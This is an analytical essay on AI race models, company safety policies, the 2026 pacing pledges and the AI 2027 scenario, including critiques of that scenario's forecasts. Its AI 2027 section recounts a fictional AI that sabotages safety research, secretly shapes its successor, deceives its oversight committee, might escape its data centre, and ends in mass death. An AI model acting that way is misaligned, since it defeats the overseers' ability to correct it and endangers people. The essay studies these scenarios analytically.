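The function s = Δ/e can connect a growth model to a risk network if the growth model simulates at least two developers. GATE doesn't, because it has a single planner. A model with two or more developers gives the leader's advantage in effective compute and the rate at which effective compute grows. Dividing the advantage by the growth rate gives the lead in time.

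Armstrong's capability units also need to be converted into months. Dropping all precautions is worth one unit, so if full precautions take 12 months, a 12-month lead is one unit. The example below uses only invented inputs. Enmity is 0.8, and the risk network gives a 2% chance of catastrophe if the leader takes full precautions and 30% if it takes none, with risk changing linearly in between.

| | Slow growth | Fast growth | Slow growth with a cap |
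|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage, in orders of magnitude | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Growth, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Lead | 4.8 months | 2 months | 2.4 months |
| Lead in Armstrong's units | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Leader's safety level | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Time spent on precautions | 6 months | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 16% | 24% | 23% |

Faster growth raises the risk because the same advantage in compute gives a shorter lead in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing shortens the time developers spend at each level of capability, and so reduces how much safety research they complete before reaching the next.

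The results then go back into the growth model. In the slow case, the leader spends six months on precautions, so advanced AI arrives six months later than in the growth model alone. Suppose the risk network gives a 30% chance that an accident before then leads the government to cap the size of training runs. The cap slows the leader more than its rival and halves the leader's advantage, as in the last column. Rerunning the race gives a risk of 23%, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 23%, or about 18%. The cap raises the risk because the leader has less time to spare for precautions. If the government also required both developers to reach a safety level of 0.6, the risk after an accident would be 13% instead of 23%.

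This depends on the shape of the curve. If a laggard that has almost caught up stops gambling, as can happen in Stafford and colleagues' model, a smaller lead might raise the leader's safety level to, say, 0.6, and the cap alone would then cut the risk to 13%. A scenario writer should therefore run both versions before describing a policy that narrows the gap between rivals.

### Anthropic's February 2026 policy change

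A company's published safety policy is one of the few places where it may put in writing how its lead over competitors affects its precautions. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment and has an appendix on competitors. The newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

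According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The same logic applies in the two-team example, where the leader lost to a rival at 0.3 when it raised its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5.

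The change is consistent with the models because it ties caution to the size of the lead, but it is weak evidence for any particular curve. A rule that applies only above some lead would make safety jump at that point, whereas in Armstrong's formula safety rises gradually. The change in behaviour may also be smaller than the change in wording. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who pushed for the new version says that earlier versions already included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

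Any developer can argue against pausing on the grounds that a less careful rival would win. This argument justifies continuing only if the rival would take fewer precautions and would win because of the pause. A company is badly placed to judge either point about its competitors, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

### The September 2026 pledges

By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI companies were caught in a game in which each does best by racing, although all would do better if nobody raced. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like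 an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers should pace frontier development and promised evaluators with similar access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

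The pledges fit the race models better than they seem to. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some privacy and staff time, but its research need not slow much, so it can go first without falling far behind. A company that limited its rate of progress alone would lose its position, and Amodei made that step depend on coordination. OpenAI's quick promise does show that one company's caution can encourage another's, but it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example mattered. Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and both companies were under pressure after their own incidents.

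Amodei's explanation is that companies also compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. None of the race models described above includes competition for staff. A modeller could add it as a reward for safety that doesn't depend on winning the race.

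The companies have only partly followed through. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few defined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties. In December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving evaluators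 the full access they had promised.

Progress shows little sign of slowing yet. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's data ran from mid-August to late October, so much of the acceleration probably came before Amodei's essay. A fair test of the pledge would compare the change in Anthropic's speed after September with the change at a rival that made no promise.

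### Objections and replies

Evolutionary models describe populations in which developers watch many others succeed or fail and copy the successful ones. These models fit the most advanced AI less well, because only a handful of companies build it and nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended human control. Copying better describes smaller decisions, such as how long to test a product. Models in which each player anticipates its rivals' choices are more suitable for a final race between two or three companies, and they don't require a large population.

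Armstrong's race also happens once, while real companies release systems every few months and can respond to what rivals did last time. Suppose instead that the payoff table for safe and unsafe developers describes one release in a series, and that each developer stays safe until the other cheats, after which both are unsafe. A developer that cheats gets 0.75 once and 0.375 from then on, instead of a steady 0.50. Cooperation holds if the chance of another release is at least 67%, or at least 82% if cheating goes unnoticed for one extra release. Cooperation is hardest to sustain near the end of a fast takeoff, when there may be few releases left.

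Economists have studied the effect of hidden progress more carefully. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities bring profit and danger, and become visible to rivals, only after a delay. Gan summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. In that model, the firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

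Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safer when teams know less about one another, but the teams in their model couldn't make agreements that depended on seeing what others did. An embedded evaluator that publishes how far ahead a company is might encourage a close rival to gamble, but confirming that the company has kept its promises helps rivals keep theirs. An evaluator could confirm this without publishing the company's lead, although METR's report on Anthropic's speed reveals something about both.

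Nobody has measured the payoffs either, and enmity is the hardest to measure. In the round trip with slow growth, changing enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the risk of catastrophe from 16% to 2%, and changing it to 1 raises the risk to 19%. With fast growth, the risk is 18% to 25% for the same values of enmity. The absolute figures are therefore unreliable, but fast growth is riskier than slow growth across this range. The models also tend to assume that the winner takes all. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that several AI systems may coexist and that developers may share safety tests. In Armstrong's terms, a market with room for several winners has lower enmity.

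Safety can also improve performance, and then developers need no outside pressure to invest in it. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a negative θ and give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that some design choices may improve both safety and performance, but that making AI agents explain their reasoning in a form people can read might slow them down. A modeller could leave out of the race any precautions developers would take anyway and apply the curve only to those that cause delays, such as holding back a finished system for months of testing.

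## AI 2027: where calculation stops and judgement begins

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that combines a forecast of AI progress with a story about what companies and governments do with it. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In October 2027 a committee votes on whether to keep using a system that may be working against its makers, and the story splits into two endings. Many of the numbers before the vote came from forecasts, but the vote and most of what follows came from judgement.

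### How the team joined numbers to a story

The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. According to the *AI 2027* website, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions, and on comments from more than 100 people. Five supplements cover compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained how the supplements informed the scenario in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026).

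| Part of the story | How it got there |
|---|---|
| Compute | Romeo Dean did most of the forecast early, and the team copied the numbers in |
| Security | Dean wrote the forecast and helped to write the matching scenes |
| AI goals | The team listed possible goals, which became the supplement, and used the likeliest |
| Timelines | The date came first, and the forecast mainly explained it |
| Takeoff | The forecast came late but affected the spacing of the milestones |
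| Politics | The team chose what it thought most likely, with help from the exercises and comments |

When the writing of AI 2027 began, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for superhuman AI was 2027. His median had moved later by publication, but shifting the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

Lifland also explained that a scenario writer who always picks the most likely event will produce too calm a story. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any one month, but it has a 60% chance of happening at least once over 30 months. Lifland thought his team had probably included too few surprises. Monte Carlo runs avoid this problem because they draw unlikely events as often as the probabilities imply.

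The calculated part of AI 2027 is how much AI speeds up AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, a multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier rises to 4 in March 2027, when AI can do all of the company's coding, then to 10 in June and 50 in September. Total progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from growth in compute, which continues at its usual pace. A multiplier of 10 gives (10 + 1) / 2, or about 5.5 times the normal speed.

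Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, put the median time from AI that can do all the coding to superintelligence at about a year. For each step, they estimated how long the work would take people without AI and how much AI would speed it up. To use invented numbers, ten years of human work sped up 25 times on average would take about five months.

### The vote

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-4 does AI research better than any person by September 2027 and has goals its makers didn't intend. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to them, as if they had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity often detect signs of thoughts about deception and takeover. Researchers also deliberately train other systems to be misaligned and find that their methods can't reliably detect or correct the problem. None of this proves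 that Agent-4 is misaligned, since the probes raise false alarms and the other systems show only what could happen.

A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. The worried researchers want to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese company with a stolen copy of an earlier OpenBrain system, is only two months behind.

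| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| Agent-4 | Secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals | Researchers question isolated copies, catch them lying and shut it down |
| Next system | Agent-5, which deceives the committee | Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read, then Safer-2, which is aligned |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
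| Deal with China | Two misaligned AIs arrange it | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one arrange it |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | People survive, under a world government that the United States controls |

Until the vote, the two endings share the same chips, research speed and two-month lead. If two of the ten members voted differently, one ending would replace the other. The equations for investment, compute and automation don't include those votes. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes that neither governments nor companies choose to slow development, so its calculation covers only the ending without a slowdown.

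Growth models become useful again once someone has chosen between the scenario's endings. In the slowdown ending, Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The government then merges rival projects into OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. A growth model could estimate how both changes affect the date of superintelligence, which AI 2027 puts four months later.

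The team wrote the race ending first. It added a second ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too sure of disaster, but does not recommend it as a plan. Lifland said the team also tried to write an ending that went well even if a slowdown of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but could not find a version with realistic international politics. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

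### The fork as a risk network

Six nodes are enough to redraw the fork.

| Node | Parents | In the story | Probability the team gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's distance behind | None | Two months | No single figure |
| Agent-4's goals | None | Hostile to OpenBrain's aims | 10–20% for the exact goals chosen |
| Evidence | Goals | Found, but circumstantial | "Very plausible" that nobody would find it |
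| Vote | Evidence, distance | 6–4 either way | None |
| Repair | Goals, vote, distance | Succeeds only after a slowdown | None |
| Human control | Goals, repair | Lost or kept | None |

The 10–20% is Lifland's rough recollection. It isn't the probability of misalignment, because many other goals would also lead to the vote, and a modeller would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

A growth model with several developers could supply the first node. The other nodes need judgement, so the figures below are invented. The rival is still two months behind, and the assumed chances are 70% that Agent-4 is misaligned, 50% that researchers then find evidence of it, and 40% that the committee then slows down.

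| Path | Chance of this path | Chance that people lose control | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 is aligned | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned, no evidence found | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Misaligned, evidence found, committee continues | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.189 |
| Misaligned, evidence found, committee slows down | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.070 |

The total risk is about 57%. On these numbers, the path where nobody finds evidence is as likely as the two voting paths together, yet *AI 2027* has no ending for it. It would probably end like the race, but it needs a different remedy. If the committee always slowed down when it saw evidence, the risk would fall only to 49%. If researchers always found evidence but the committee's voting odds stayed the same, it would fall to 52%. Both changes together would cut it to 35%, because finding evidence lowers the risk only if the committee acts on it.

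The last row also contains two stories, one in which the repair works and one in which it fails, but the published ending covers only the first. A slowdown that comes too late may be the most instructive story to add, because the team couldn't write a happy ending for it.

The scenario's notes suggest other ways the story could branch. If AI systems still reason in readable English when they automate research, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the team says its story would then be more optimistic. Agent-4 might also try to escape from its data centre instead of working patiently from within, which would make hidden evidence public and serve as a warning. China could steal a different system or fail to steal any, which would change OpenBrain's lead. Even if the AI is aligned, members of the committee could use it to seize power. The slowdown ending raises this danger, but the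 seizure doesn't happen.

The vote also needs more than two values. In the story, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes extra safety training at almost full speed. The real OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September 2026 matches neither ending. The other extreme is a long slowdown by agreement. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, spoke in support of it. The AI Futures Project has since added a story about superhuman AIs competing for control (AI Futures Project blog). A writer can use value of information to help choose among these branches.

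### Criticism of the timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. The first extends METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. The leading system in March 2025 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten years.

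Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes about 16 doublings. At a steady pace, they would take 73 months, ending in 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that trend, the same doublings would take 37 months, ending in spring 2028, not counting any help from AI in research.

The curve's doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. Even if AI in March 2025 could manage only one-second tasks, the curve would reach ten-year tasks just five months later than before. Lifland and Jurkovic justified the curve partly by METR's finding that recent doublings were faster, though that finding rested on few data points. They also argued that someone who can handle a one-month task needs little extra skill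 for a two-month one.

The second method estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps in abilities such as working on large codebases and without feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, though AI's own contribution to research would shorten that time.

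| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland, April 2025 | Lifland, May 2025 | Jurkovic, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2030 | 2027 |
| After allowing for other factors | 2030 | Not updated | 2028 |

The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the blogger titotal (2025), who held that most of the objections also applied to the May version. It mainly objects to the superexponential curve. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees that the curve is poorly justified but defends the use of imperfect models. Its writer had set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's critique but argues that it sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

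*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection to the second method that people are poor at guessing which skills a job needs, so they discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal than RE-Bench is. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the list of gaps is complete.

The forecasters made several corrections. By July 2025, changes to the model had moved the median back by 1.5 years. In December they disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it reached the superhuman coder stage. In their example, the multiplier halfway to that stage should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error had brought the median forward by about nine months. They also replaced a graph on the website that hadn't come from the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*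 (2025), which replaced the original model, puts full coding automation three to five years later.

### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events take about one and a half times as long as predicted.

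| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Coding time horizon | Path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times that pace |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Compute mostly kept pace with AI 2027's forecast, though the largest training run may not have. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research was well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecast's starting value was too high. The AI Futures Project set that value before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed developers down.

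The 65% depends on how the graders averaged. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. The graders averaged by category instead because they considered compute a less direct sign of progress. That is reasonable, but they were grading their own predictions. In a later comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the team said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was about on track.

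At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The team graded each event separately, in words, and judged most of them on pace. As predicted, AI agents appeared as personal assistants that few people used, and coding agents became valuable. Some of these successes were easy, and the team conceded that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true in April 2025. It also listed a possible miss, because it had expected no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

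This kind of grading tests whether the world is moving along the predicted path, and how fast. It can't test the fork between the two endings, because no prediction for 2025 concerned an AI scheming against its developers or a committee deciding how to respond. A reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. A high score on revenue and compute is therefore almost no evidence for either ending.

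A slower pace would change the setting of the vote, though it can't be used to judge the vote itself. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the committee would meet around February 2029 instead of October 2027, just after a new US president takes office. Regulators would also have had 16 more months to write rules. A writer who delays the scenario's dates therefore can't assume the vote would still be 6–4.

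AI 2027 put other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but the graders found a gap of only zero to two months between the leading companies. With American rivals that close, a company that slowed down alone would probably lose its lead to one of them before China caught up. A committee overseeing a single company, like the one that votes at the scenario's fork, therefore could not bring about the slowdown it voted for.
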